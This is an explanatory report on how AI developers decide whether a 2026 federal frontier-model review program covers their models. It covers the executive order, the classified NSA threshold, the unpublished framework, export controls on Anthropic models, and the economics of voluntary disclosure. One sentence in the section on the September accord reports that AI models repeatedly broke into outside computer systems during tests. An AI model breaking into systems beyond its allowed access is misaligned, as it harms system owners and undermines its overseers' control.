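# Developer self-designation: letting AI companies decide which models a federal program covers

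## What a regulatory trigger is and who decides that it is met

Under developer self-designation, the company that builds an AI model decides whether a government program covers the model, or whether anyone else gets to make that decision. Before an agency can test a model, delay its release or fine its maker, somebody has to decide that the agency's rules apply to the model. Under the main federal program for the most capable American models, created in June 2026, the developer has a large say in that decision.

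Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2 and the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a voluntary review. A developer can give the government up to 30 days with a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose cyber capabilities pass a certain threshold, before other outside partners get it. Agencies had 60 days to set the threshold and the procedure. On June 26, with five weeks left, OpenAI was ready to launch its next model, GPT-5.6, which press reports called Sol. The company said the model did not cross OpenAI's own risk threshold, according to the Winnipeg Free Press in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Officials asked for a restricted launch anyway, and OpenAI agreed, giving access only to a small group of partners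 whose names it had shared with the government. The broad launch waited for approval in July, according to the Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

OpenAI's own test was negative and the government had not finished its test, but the model still went through something like a review. A company that finishes a model now is in a different but hardly easier position, because the threshold is classified and officials will share it with developers only "as appropriate", as Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins concluded in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* that a developer whose model has significant cyber capabilities should expect to have to ask the government whether the label applies.

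### The trigger and four questions about it

A regulatory trigger is the condition that brings a product or company under a set of rules. Biotechnology lawyers have used the term for years. *Plants Developed by New Genetic Modification Techniques*, a comparison of rules inside and outside the European Union, concluded that the details of a trigger mattered more than the choice between regulating a product and regulating the process that made it. For AI, *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that nobody can enforce or comply with a rule about a category of product without some way to tell which products belong to it. If the line is unclear, some companies overcomply out of caution, while others undercomply by accident and are punished for it.

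Wording is only part of the story, though. The same sentence can work very differently depending on whether a regulator or the company reads it. Four questions bring this out:

- Who writes the criterion?
- Who applies it to a given product?
- Who can overturn the answer?
- What does a wrong answer cost?

Whoever writes the criterion also has to keep it up to date, which is hard. In the 1990s, US export rules defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon reached that threshold, so the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly, and eventually the unit of measurement became useless. *Legal Considerations* uses this episode to argue that agencies should be allowed to revise such numbers because they can move faster than legislatures.

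A bill can specify who applies its criterion in a clause that is easy to miss. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered AI models that took more than a stated amount of computation to train and cost more than $100 million. The bill counted the cost "as reasonably assessed by the developer", so the developer would have calculated whether a model met the cost threshold that the legislature had written. Because the assessment had to be reasonable, somebody else could have disputed it.

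If nobody can overturn a decision about whether a trigger is met, that decision is final even if it is wrong. The power to overturn it usually goes to regulators and courts, and courts can also overturn the criterion itself. In 2010 the US Department of Energy defined a "small electric motor" as one of between 0.25 and 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. The association lost because courts at that time deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court has since ended that deference, so a company that challenges an agency's definition of "frontier model" may have a better chance of winning, at least where Congress has not clearly told the agency to define the term.

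Under-designation and over-designation harm different people. Under-designation, or leaving out a product that meets the trigger's purpose or wording, exposes the public to a risk that the rules should have reduced. The company faces consequences only if there is a backstop, which is a power or penalty that applies when a company misclassifies its product. Over-designation, or including a product that nobody has shown to meet the trigger, takes up the time of the company and of reviewers who could have looked at something else.

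### What an AI trigger can measure

Most triggers in AI law are meant to identify frontier models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses the term for a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year, judged by performance benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) compares this with the legal definitions and notes that the term describes a model's position relative to others rather than a technology. Last year's frontier model can be ordinary this year even if nobody has changed it. A legislature that wants to impose duties needs a trigger that stays stable for longer.

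The usual trigger is training compute, the number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations or FLOP, that computers perform while a model learns. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. The European threshold is ten times lower. The research group Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above the European threshold by June 2025. The largest training runs probably passed the Californian one during that year, according to the Inside Privacy summary *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*.

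Compute has an advantage on the question of who decides, because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an outsider with the records can check the figure. But compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. *Beyond Training* (2026) relays four ways to get frontier capabilities from a model that stays below the compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse components of other models, expand a model, or have a model do much more computation when it answers.

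A capability evaluation addresses the concern more directly by testing what a finished model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit flaws in software. Good tests are hard to build, and nobody can run one until the model exists. The more important difficulty here is that before release, the model is on the developer's computers, so an outside tester needs the developer's permission to access it. A trigger based on capability therefore tends to depend on the developer's cooperation, even if the law gives someone else the final decision.

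Weights are the numbers that training produces and that make up a model. Developers of open models publish the weights for anyone to download, while developers of closed models keep them and sell access. This distinction can be part of a trigger. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the White House left open models out of the 2026 framework altogether. A developer's decision about how to release a model therefore also affects whether the program covers it.

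### Bright lines, official designation and self-designation

A bright-line threshold is a trigger set by a measurable number. Under the federal wage law, for example, a business with annual revenue below $500,000 falls outside enterprise coverage. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) collects many such thresholds and groups the options for AI by what they measure: the developer (such as its headcount), the cost of building the model, the model's properties, or its impact on the world. It recommends choosing the measure that fits the rule's purpose, so a law against misuse of dangerous capabilities would use test results, while a law meant to spare startups would use the developer's size.

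Official designation means a public authority decides that a product or company is covered. The European Commission can do this on its own initiative for a general-purpose AI model that it judges to carry systemic risk.

Self-designation means that the regulated company decides whether its own product meets the trigger, or controls whether anyone else can decide. An American factory does this when it decides whether its waste counts as hazardous.

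A bright line is a kind of criterion, whereas official designation and self-designation determine who applies the criterion, so the three are not rival options. A law can combine a bright line with self-designation, and most laws with a number in them do, because the company has the figures and can check them against the number first. The literature tends to overlook this. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sorts legal definitions by how they bring AI into scope: a written description, a quantitative threshold, the context of use, the kind of content produced, or formal designation by a public authority. Only the last category specifies who decides. There is no category for designation by the developer, although a description or a threshold often leaves the developer to decide whether its model is covered.

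A numerical threshold leaves less room for argument, but it doesn't remove it. *Studying AI Act Mentions (2026)* examined what people who publish models on the sharing site Hugging Face write about the EU AI Act. One owner mistook a compute figure in the European Commission's non-binding guidelines for a threshold in the law itself, and concluded that the model was not a general-purpose one. Even if that conclusion was correct, it would have lifted only some of the possible duties. The mistake seems honest, and it shows that self-designation can go wrong even when no one is trying to avoid a rule.

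### Near relatives

Several other arrangements also rely on a company's word, and people often run them together with self-designation.

Self-certification comes after the trigger, when a company that everyone agrees is covered vouches for its own compliance. A single law can use both self-designation and self-certification. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes how the European AI Act relies mainly on providers to classify the risk level of their systems, which is self-designation, and to determine whether they have met the obligations that follow, which is self-certification. A mistake in classification does more damage than one in self-certification, since a company that wrongly puts its system in a lower class may never have to certify its compliance.

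In self-reporting, the company discloses a fact or a breach. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger. The company does not decide whether the law covers it, though it must judge whether an event was serious enough to report. In delegated review, the company's own staff act for the regulator, as engineers at aircraft manufacturers do when they make safety findings on behalf of the aviation authority. The company pays them, but they apply the regulator's rules, under its supervision, to a product that is clearly covered.

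*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a related concept, "self-defined compliance scope", in which rules let companies set their own thresholds. In the European case, the paper finds that providers have latitude in how strictly they apply safeguards to a covered model, but the law determines which models are covered.

Opting in to a voluntary program is the related concept most easily confused with self-designation. Companies have opted in for years while designating very little. The law firm Taft notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had all submitted models for testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body within the US Commerce Department, before the 2026 order. Two earlier agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave the government access to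 "major new models" both before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A company that signs such an agreement makes one decision, about itself, and its new models are then covered as they appear. The remaining room for discretion is in deciding which models count as "major".

Opting in model by model is different because it lets the developer choose what the program covers. Suppose a developer builds four models in a year and decides separately whether to bring each one to the government. If it brings two, the program covers at most those two. The official who examines them may apply a strict criterion with complete independence, but has no chance to apply it to the others. This is self-designation under the second half of the definition above, because the company controls whether anyone else gets to decide.

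Under Executive Order 14409, developers "would be able to" ask the government whether "model(s) under development" meet the designation, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the determination. Breaking Defense (2026) argued that there is no opting out of the NSA's oversight and quoted Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, as saying that being labeled a covered frontier model is not voluntary at all. That is fair about the label, since the NSA could test a model already on the market without asking anyone. Before release, however, the NSA needs access to the model, and the order gives it no power to demand that access. Officials can still ask, and the GPT-5.6 launch suggests that a request can put strong pressure on a developer, but that pressure does not come from the order's terms.

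The table applies the four questions to this program and to four other regimes.

| Regime | Who writes the criterion | Who applies it | Who can overturn the answer | What a wrong answer costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal AI review (2026) | NSA director, in consultation with other officials; classified | NSA director, before release only if the developer grants access | The order names nobody | The order sets no penalty |
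| California's SB 53 | State legislature | Developer | State attorney general, through the courts | Civil penalties |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | EU legislators; the Commission can adjust the number | Developer, which must notify; the Commission can also designate | Commission and EU courts | Fines |
| US hazardous waste rules | Congress and the Environmental Protection Agency | Company that produces the waste | Federal or state regulators | Civil and criminal penalties |
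| US wage law, revenue test | Congress | Employer | Labor Department or a court | Back pay and damages |

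## How a model comes under the 2026 federal review program

The review program in Executive Order 14409 takes up a single section, less than a page in the Federal Register. Most of the rest of the order is about defending computer systems. Agencies had 30 days to start strengthening federal networks, and the Treasury had to form a clearinghouse through which officials and companies would find and repair software flaws. Agencies should also help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get tools that include covered frontier models. Officials therefore want to examine these models early and also want defenders to have them.

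### What the order lets a developer do

Section 3(a) required the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to build a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold for the label. Only those capabilities count, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside this definition. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), the draft that Politico had reported on in May did not mention NIST.

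Section 3(b) gives developers three options, one of which is to ask for a determination while a model is under development. The order sets no deadline for the answer.

The developer can also give the government access to a covered model up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get it. News reports often describe this as 30 days before release. The two could differ by weeks if a company launches in stages, because the order sets no limit on how long the partners-only stage lasts. The company's protections during government access include confidentiality, limits on use and precautions against leaks by insiders.

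The company's remaining option is to work with officials to choose the trusted partners, with the aim of making critical infrastructure more secure. The order doesn't settle who decides if they disagree.

Section 3 assigns duties only to agencies and officials, so labeling a model as covered adds none for its developer. A company could learn that its model is covered, decline to hand it over and release it the next day without violating the order.

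Section 3(c) bars officials from treating anything in section 3 as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers that other laws already give departments, such as the Commerce Department's power to restrict exports. Under section 5, the order also creates no enforceable rights, so a company that objected to the label would have to sue under some other law.

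### Who decides about a particular model

The order is less clear than most summaries suggest about who judges an individual model. Section 3(a) directs the agencies to "determine the threshold" for the label, and the next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director. Read literally, this means the director sets the threshold. Under Section 3(b), developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a model meets the threshold, but the section names no official.

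Commentators have mostly read the sentence more broadly. Tech Policy Press and Washington Technology both took it to mean that the NSA decides whether a model crosses the threshold. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) noted that an intelligence agency would make the final determination, rather than a civilian body such as NIST. This broader reading is an inference, and the sentence could mean less, but it makes sense because someone has to compare models with the threshold, and the NSA is the obvious candidate to do that with classified tests.

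Reporting since August suggests that several administration officials are involved in the review in practice. Sources told Axios that no single office or agency would be in charge. According to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the White House had not given any one department or official full responsibility, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick were leading the work together. Neither account identifies who would tell a company that its model is covered.

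Developers do not formally designate their own models, but they control whether a model enters the program before release. The order is usually read as giving the NSA director the power to designate models. Neither the order nor the reporting on how agencies are carrying it out describes a way for a company to apply the designation itself or refuse it.

A company that has nearly finished a model that might qualify can choose whether to ask for a determination. If it asks, officials need access to the model to run their tests. If they conclude that the model is covered, the company can still decide whether to leave it with the government for up to 30 days and whether to let officials help choose its first users. The order does not penalize a company for withdrawing before or after the determination.

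The order's confidentiality and intellectual-property protections apply to the sharing of covered frontier models, but a company that asks for a determination doesn't yet know whether its model is covered. It has to expose the model to testing before the protections apply. The agencies may have fixed this gap in the framework they wrote over the summer, which they have not published.

### The August framework

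The order left most of the practical details to that framework, which the agencies had to design with developers by the start of August. On August 3 a White House official told Axios that the framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and the official said the administration was in touch with "many more" companies. The briefing took place at the White House the next day. 高 reports that more than ten companies attended, including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said only a handful did.

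Accounts of how the meeting ended also differ. Nolan wrote that the companies agreed to the arrangement. Forlini (2026), reporting for Fortune on the day of the meeting, said it was unclear whether the text was final and that the participants had raised the possibility of another event.

Only companies in the process will get the framework's details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. The framework isn't classified, but the official who announced its completion said the White House still didn't have to "broadcast" it. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed the models it covers among the things outsiders didn't know. Public information about the framework comes mainly from unnamed people who attended the briefing or heard about it. Their accounts agree on the main points, though partly because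 reporters relayed one another's work.

Sources told Axios that a covered frontier model is one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. They said the text doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", and a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan the same.

The framework doesn't match the order very well. Under the order, a model's label depends on its scores on classified cyber tests, whether or not its weights are public. The framework excludes open models, but its reference to national security could cover biological or chemical risks that the order doesn't mention. Perhaps the classified threshold supplies the missing definitions, so that a model presents a national security risk exactly when it passes the cyber tests, but outsiders can't check this.

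"State-of-the-art" is the harder term for a developer deciding whether to come forward. It could mean the single best model, anything close to the best, or the best at one task, such as finding software flaws. A company whose competitor released a stronger model last week might conclude in good faith that its own model no longer qualifies. Axios reported that many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework, but without a definition those companies can't be sure they do.

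The exemption for open models is the best-documented part of the framework. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) confirmed it for Politico in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. According to Axios, the framework also expressly states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. The exemption may not last, though. 高 reported that, according to two participants, presidential advisers had told the companies the government would not begin voluntary tests of open models for the time being.

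Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. A model can change a great deal late in training, so a test of an early version may miss what the final one can do. But the order lets a company ask about a model still under development, and Axios found that companies wanted to know early whether their models were likely to fall under the framework. A company that waits until its model is nearly ready will get its answer when a delay would be most disruptive.

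The review would also be inconvenient. During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan took this to mean that the company's own staff might lose some or all access to their best model while the government examined it. That would be a serious restriction for a company that uses its unreleased models for research and programming. It would also address what companies do with a model before they release it, a problem that most proposals for AI rules have neglected.

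Reporters could not establish who the trusted partners would be or whether they could include foreign governments. The European Union declined to comment to Axios on the question. Before the briefing, five Democratic senators had written to the White House asking for the criteria officials use to evaluate models.

Secrecy can also affect who enters the program. People in the industry told Semafor that firms left out of the briefing might not opt in, because they didn't know enough about what they would be joining. Since the program's coverage depends on developers coming forward, an invitation to the briefing works as a first filter. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September a coalition from the left and the right was asking for the framework to be published.

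### The testing agreements with CAISI

CAISI, part of NIST, was testing models by agreement before the order. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and it had renegotiated its earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. Like the earlier ones, the new agreements allow testing before and after release, and they also cover related research, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

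The CAISI agreements involve no threshold or label. CAISI can examine a model without first establishing that it is dangerous enough, because the company has already consented to testing. Under the NSA process, the 30-day access applies only to covered models. The executive order doesn't mention CAISI, and it gives NIST a role in designing the classified process but not in deciding which models are covered. A large developer could therefore deal with both CAISI, in the Commerce Department, and the NSA, an intelligence agency, under different terms.

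Critics of the order would prefer civilian oversight. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill for civilian-led federal oversight called the FRONTIER Act, told Fortune that AI governance belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned". However, CAISI's own standing was unsettled in the spring. Its director, Chris Fall, had just replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee who had reportedly lost the job after four days.

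An agreement with CAISI also gives a company no immunity from the rest of the Commerce Department, as Anthropic found out in June.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in June and July

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was the version the public could use. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on its use by foreigners, but Anthropic took both models offline, so the public as a whole lost access.

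The government's concern was security. Anthropic replied that other models on the market already had the capability in question and that cybersecurity defenders routinely used it. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same argument in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the government's letter "standardless" and thought personal conflicts had played a part. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries.

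In an essay that same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a frontier model if a third-party assessment showed unacceptable risks. He had also asked for protection against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. The June controls gave the government the power to block models without those protections.

Lutnick later lifted the controls in a letter listing Anthropic's commitments. The company would look for security risks proactively, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models, while Mythos 5 would go only to approved American organizations. The promise about future models matters most here because it gives up at least part of a choice other developers still have, which is to decide model by model whether to approach the government. How much Anthropic gave up depends on what "coordinate" means,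 which the Atlantic Council account doesn't define.

OpenAI followed with a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on June 26, after showing officials its plans and the models' capabilities. Because the company had planned to give everyone access at once, chief executive Sam Altman called the restriction "bad news" in a post that the Center for American Progress quotes.

Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list of early users. OpenAI said only that it had shared the participants' names with the government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that the government had vetted them, and another account said that officials had to approve them one by one. If the latter two accounts are right, the government decided who could use a commercial product rather than just receiving a list of users. On July 8, twelve days after the preview began, Axios reported that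 the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch, and the public got the model the next day.

On July 21, Google announced that officials had received early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Forlini lists this case with the other two and mentions no dispute or delay. Google may have wanted to avoid what happened to its competitors, or it may have wanted an expert opinion on a model made for cybersecurity.

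All of this happened before the agencies finished the framework, so it shows what the government was willing to do without the framework's terms, not how those terms work. For GPT-5.6, officials and the company improvised a partners-only stage much like the one in the order.

### Voluntary program or licensing system

People who disagree about whether the program is voluntary often disagree about what it includes. A developer can stay out if the program consists only of section 3 and the framework, but staying out looks much riskier if it also includes the export controls and the request to OpenAI.

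Just Security argued for the first view from the order's text and legal basis. The order describes both the clearinghouse and the review of frontier models as voluntary, and it invokes no statute that would allow anything else. Just Security argued that an administration that tried to require permits without such a statute would quickly lose in court. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* likewise read section 3(c) as ending the idea of an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. It added that such an agency would need the government benchmark in the same section in order to work.

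Others, on both the left and the right, say the program amounts to licensing. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited preview, argued that the order had in effect created an involuntary licensing or preapproval system, and that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 proved it. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was heading for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than what its predecessor had done. The progressive Center for American Progress concedes that no single step created a licensing system but argues that the steps together amount to one. It says the government now sets the standards for powerful models, decides who gets them early and determines when the public can have them.

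Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, offers a milder version. She calls the arrangement a system of soft compliance. In her view, a company is nominally free to refuse, but in practice it cannot once the White House decides that a model poses a national security risk. PYMNTS relayed a related complaint from Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, who called the approvals "almost vibes-based" because the government had neither prepared for the work nor hired the experts to do it.

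The legal case for calling the program voluntary is strong, but it doesn't cover what happened in June. Commerce used export controls, and section 3(c) restricts only what officials can do under section 3. Just Security's prediction of a court defeat applies to an administration with no other statute to rely on. An administration that can use export law may not need a licensing statute to get a model off the market.

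The evidence for a licensing system comes mostly from two companies in one month and is thinner than its proponents' confidence suggests. The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI took note of Anthropic's treatment. It probably did, but that doesn't establish why OpenAI agreed to a two-week delay. OpenAI also does business with the Defense Department and might have agreed in order to stay on good terms with a customer. The center doesn't claim that the action against Anthropic was necessarily improper, and it allows that another administration might have done the same.

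A licensing system also applies to everyone who makes a certain kind of product, whereas the pressure in June worked on models that officials already knew about. Anthropic's were on the market, and OpenAI had previewed GPT-5.6 for the government. Officials could not have made the same request about a model they had never heard of. A company they aren't watching can still launch a powerful model without asking anyone. It would risk export controls afterwards, but it can't estimate that risk because no published rule connects those controls with a failure to seek review.

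Developers are therefore legally free to stay out of the program, but how much choice they have in practice varies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google probably have little choice about a major release. A less prominent developer has more, and it may also be less likely to know whether its model qualifies.

### The Joint Commitment of September 29

The White House added another arrangement on September 29, after AI models had repeatedly broken into outside computer systems during tests. Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

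The one-page text calls for four layers of control, described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). First, a company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including biological, chemical and cybersecurity threats. Second, an internal team should check that the monitoring works. Third, the company should bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Fourth, an independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure someone fixes the problems.

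Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. The text leaves open turning the measures into laws or regulations later. Basu's (2026) *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* reports that Amodei described the accord as only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*.

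Two weeks later, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the accord as a step toward self-regulation, though with questions still open, including coverage. The commitment applies to "companies training and deploying frontier models". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, which quotes the text at length, reports no definition of a frontier model, no threshold and no official who would decide which models qualify.

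The phrase is broader than the August definition in some ways. It makes no exception for open models, which matters because Meta and Nvidia both favor them. It also covers training, whereas the federal review applies to models that are almost ready to launch. A model that never went to the NSA could therefore fall under the accord months before its release. But its developer would decide whether it does, and no official would have a say, so the accord relies on self-designation more fully than the executive order does.

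## Why a developer would designate a model, and why it would not

Under both the executive order and the September accord, a developer decides whether to bring a model forward, and it will usually do so only if that pays. Four quantities describe the choice. Let b be the benefit of being covered and c the cost of the delay and scrutiny that come with it. Let p be the chance that someone with power over the company challenges it for leaving the model out, and s the loss if that happens. A company that thinks only about money designates the model when

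b + p·s > c

The product p·s is the expected loss from staying out, so the left side adds up the reasons for coming forward.

A developer that designates a model under the federal program faces a wait of up to 30 days, during which its own staff may lose access to their best model. It also risks getting a label it thinks is wrong. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) pointed out that developers can do little to contest a determination, because the record is classified and the order defines no standard.

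One possible source of b is the plan, in the order's Federal Register text, to get covered frontier models to those who defend computer systems. The label could therefore bring in customers, though the order doesn't promise any purchases.

The order sets no penalty, so s has to come from elsewhere, such as export controls like those that took Anthropic's models offline in June, or lawsuits after an accident. Only losses that designation would prevent belong in s. If officials would restrict a dangerous model whether or not its developer approached them, the prospect of restrictions gives the developer no reason to do so. Approaching officials can also draw their attention to a model they would otherwise have missed, which adds to c.

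Developers have the least evidence when they estimate p. In August, the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) released a Senate letter asking the administration what standards it uses to decide whether a model is risky enough to restrict. Until those standards are public, each company must guess p from a few cases.

### A safe model and a risky one

Suppose that coverage is worth $20 million to a developer and that a successful challenge would cost it $400 million. (These figures and those in the later examples are invented, and all amounts are in millions of dollars.) Reviewing a safe model costs its developer 60, mostly because of the delay. Reviewing a risky model costs 180, because the reviewers are likely to find problems, ask for changes and recommend a slower release.

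The safe model enters the program when 20 + 400p is more than 60, which means p is above 0.1. The risky model enters only when 20 + 400p is more than 180, which means p is above 0.4.

| Chance of a challenge (p) | b + p·s | Safe model (c = 60) | Risky model (c = 180) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40 | Stays out | Stays out |
| 0.2 | 100 | Enters | Stays out |
| 0.5 | 220 | Enters | Enters |

At p = 0.2, the program covers the safe model but not the risky one. Economists call this adverse selection, which happens when the terms of an offer attract the wrong participants. The classic example is health insurance, which appeals most to people who expect to be ill.

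A government that wanted to review the risky model could change any of the four quantities. With p still at 0.2, it could raise s above 800, raise b above 100 or bring c below 100. But a reward big enough to persuade the risky model's developer to designate it would also go to the safe model's developer, who would have designated anyway. A cheaper review might be cheaper because it is less thorough.

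The example assumes that the two models differ only in the cost of a review. If officials were more likely to challenge a dangerous model, with p at 0.5 for the risky model and 0.2 for the safe one, both would enter. Officials could target dangerous models this way if the danger were easy to spot from outside. A model that criminals have used to shut down a hospital will certainly get attention, but by then it is too late to review it before release.

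The developer also counts only its own losses. If an accident with an AI model would cost the whole industry 2,000 in lost business and new regulation, and the developer would bear a fifth of that, its s is 400. Lenox (2004) argues in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the industry as a whole often bears the costs when companies fail to regulate their own pollution. Staying out of the program can therefore be worth the risk to the developer even when it is not worth the risk to everyone.

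### Whether silence gives a developer away

According to a well-known argument, a program like this needs no penalties. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. If companies can prove that their products are good, customers will take a company's silence as a sign that its product is bad. This puts pressure on the best company to disclose, then on the next best, and so on down to the second worst.

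In a simple example, five developers each have one model. If customers knew how safe each model was, they would pay 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 for them. Each developer knows its own model's value and can prove it for free. Customers know the five values but not which model has which.

If no developer proves what its model is worth, customers offer 60, the average value, for each of the five models. The developer of the 100 model can get more by proving its value, so it does. The other four average 50, so customers lower their offer to that, and the developer of the 80 model now gains by proving its value too. The remaining three average 40, which leads the developer of the 60 model to do the same. The last two average 30, so the developer of the 40 model also proves its value. Only the developer of the 20 model is still silent, so customers know what that model is worth. Economists call this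 process unraveling.

If designation worked this way, customers would infer that a developer that skipped the review had something to hide. But this argument depends on strong assumptions. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) lists two from the literature: that disclosure is free and that customers know the company has the information.

Suppose that proving a model's value costs 15. The first three developers still gain from proving it, but the developer of the model worth 40 would keep only 25 after the cost and can get 30 by offering no proof. The two worst models therefore stay unproven. In a federal review, the cost also tends to rise with the risk, which stops the process sooner. If proving the value of the model worth 60 cost 25, its developer would keep only 35 and would rather take the 40 that customers offer for an unproven model.

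The incentive to designate a model also depends on how much models differ. In the main theoretical model in *Information Divergence*, the difference in value between neighboring types keeps shrinking, so any cost of disclosure prevents full disclosure. Leading AI developers with similar models might face the same problem, since none would gain much by setting itself apart from the next one down.

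However, *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) finds that a higher cost can either increase or reduce disclosure when investors process information imperfectly, because a change in who discloses also changes what investors infer from nondisclosure. The inequality above omits this effect because it treats b as fixed. Part of b is the difference between how customers view a covered model and how they view a developer that doesn't designate its model, and that difference depends on what other developers do.

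Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unraveling also fails when a silent company might simply have nothing to report. Suppose that half of all developers, whatever the quality of their models, have no usable test results. Customers can't lower their offers to silent developers very far, because many of those developers have good models. In the example, customers would offer about 51 for a silent developer's model. The developer of the 60 model would still disclose its results, but the developers of the 40 and 20 models would stay silent and get more than their models are worth, because customers couldn't distinguish them from developers without results.

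People are also less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, ran a laboratory game in which senders with private information could disclose or withhold it, and receivers then had to act. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld was closely related to what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Officials and customers get little such feedback on frontier models, since each developer releases only a few a year and the consequences of a bad one may take months to appear.

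An experiment with AI products supports the same conclusion. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026), Erlei, Cau and colleagues asked people to complete three kinds of task, such as spotting fake hotel reviews. Participants could hand each decision to one of ten AI systems. When they had no information about quality, they used AI too little if few of the systems were bad and too much if many were. They learned only slightly over the rounds. Because the researchers decided what participants could see, the experiment shows how people respond to missing information but not how companies choose what to reveal.

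Showing people each system's accuracy helped them avoid the bad ones, but showing them the quality of its data did not. Even with full information, they handed over only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. If people are this reluctant to rely on good models that have been approved, a developer gains less from designating a model than the five-model example assumes.

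Erlei and colleagues also review evidence from real markets, including food labels. When nutrition labels were voluntary, healthy products tended to carry them and unhealthy ones often didn't. Making the labels mandatory changed what people bought. If customers had already assumed the worst about unlabeled products, as the theory predicts, they would have learned little from mandatory labels.

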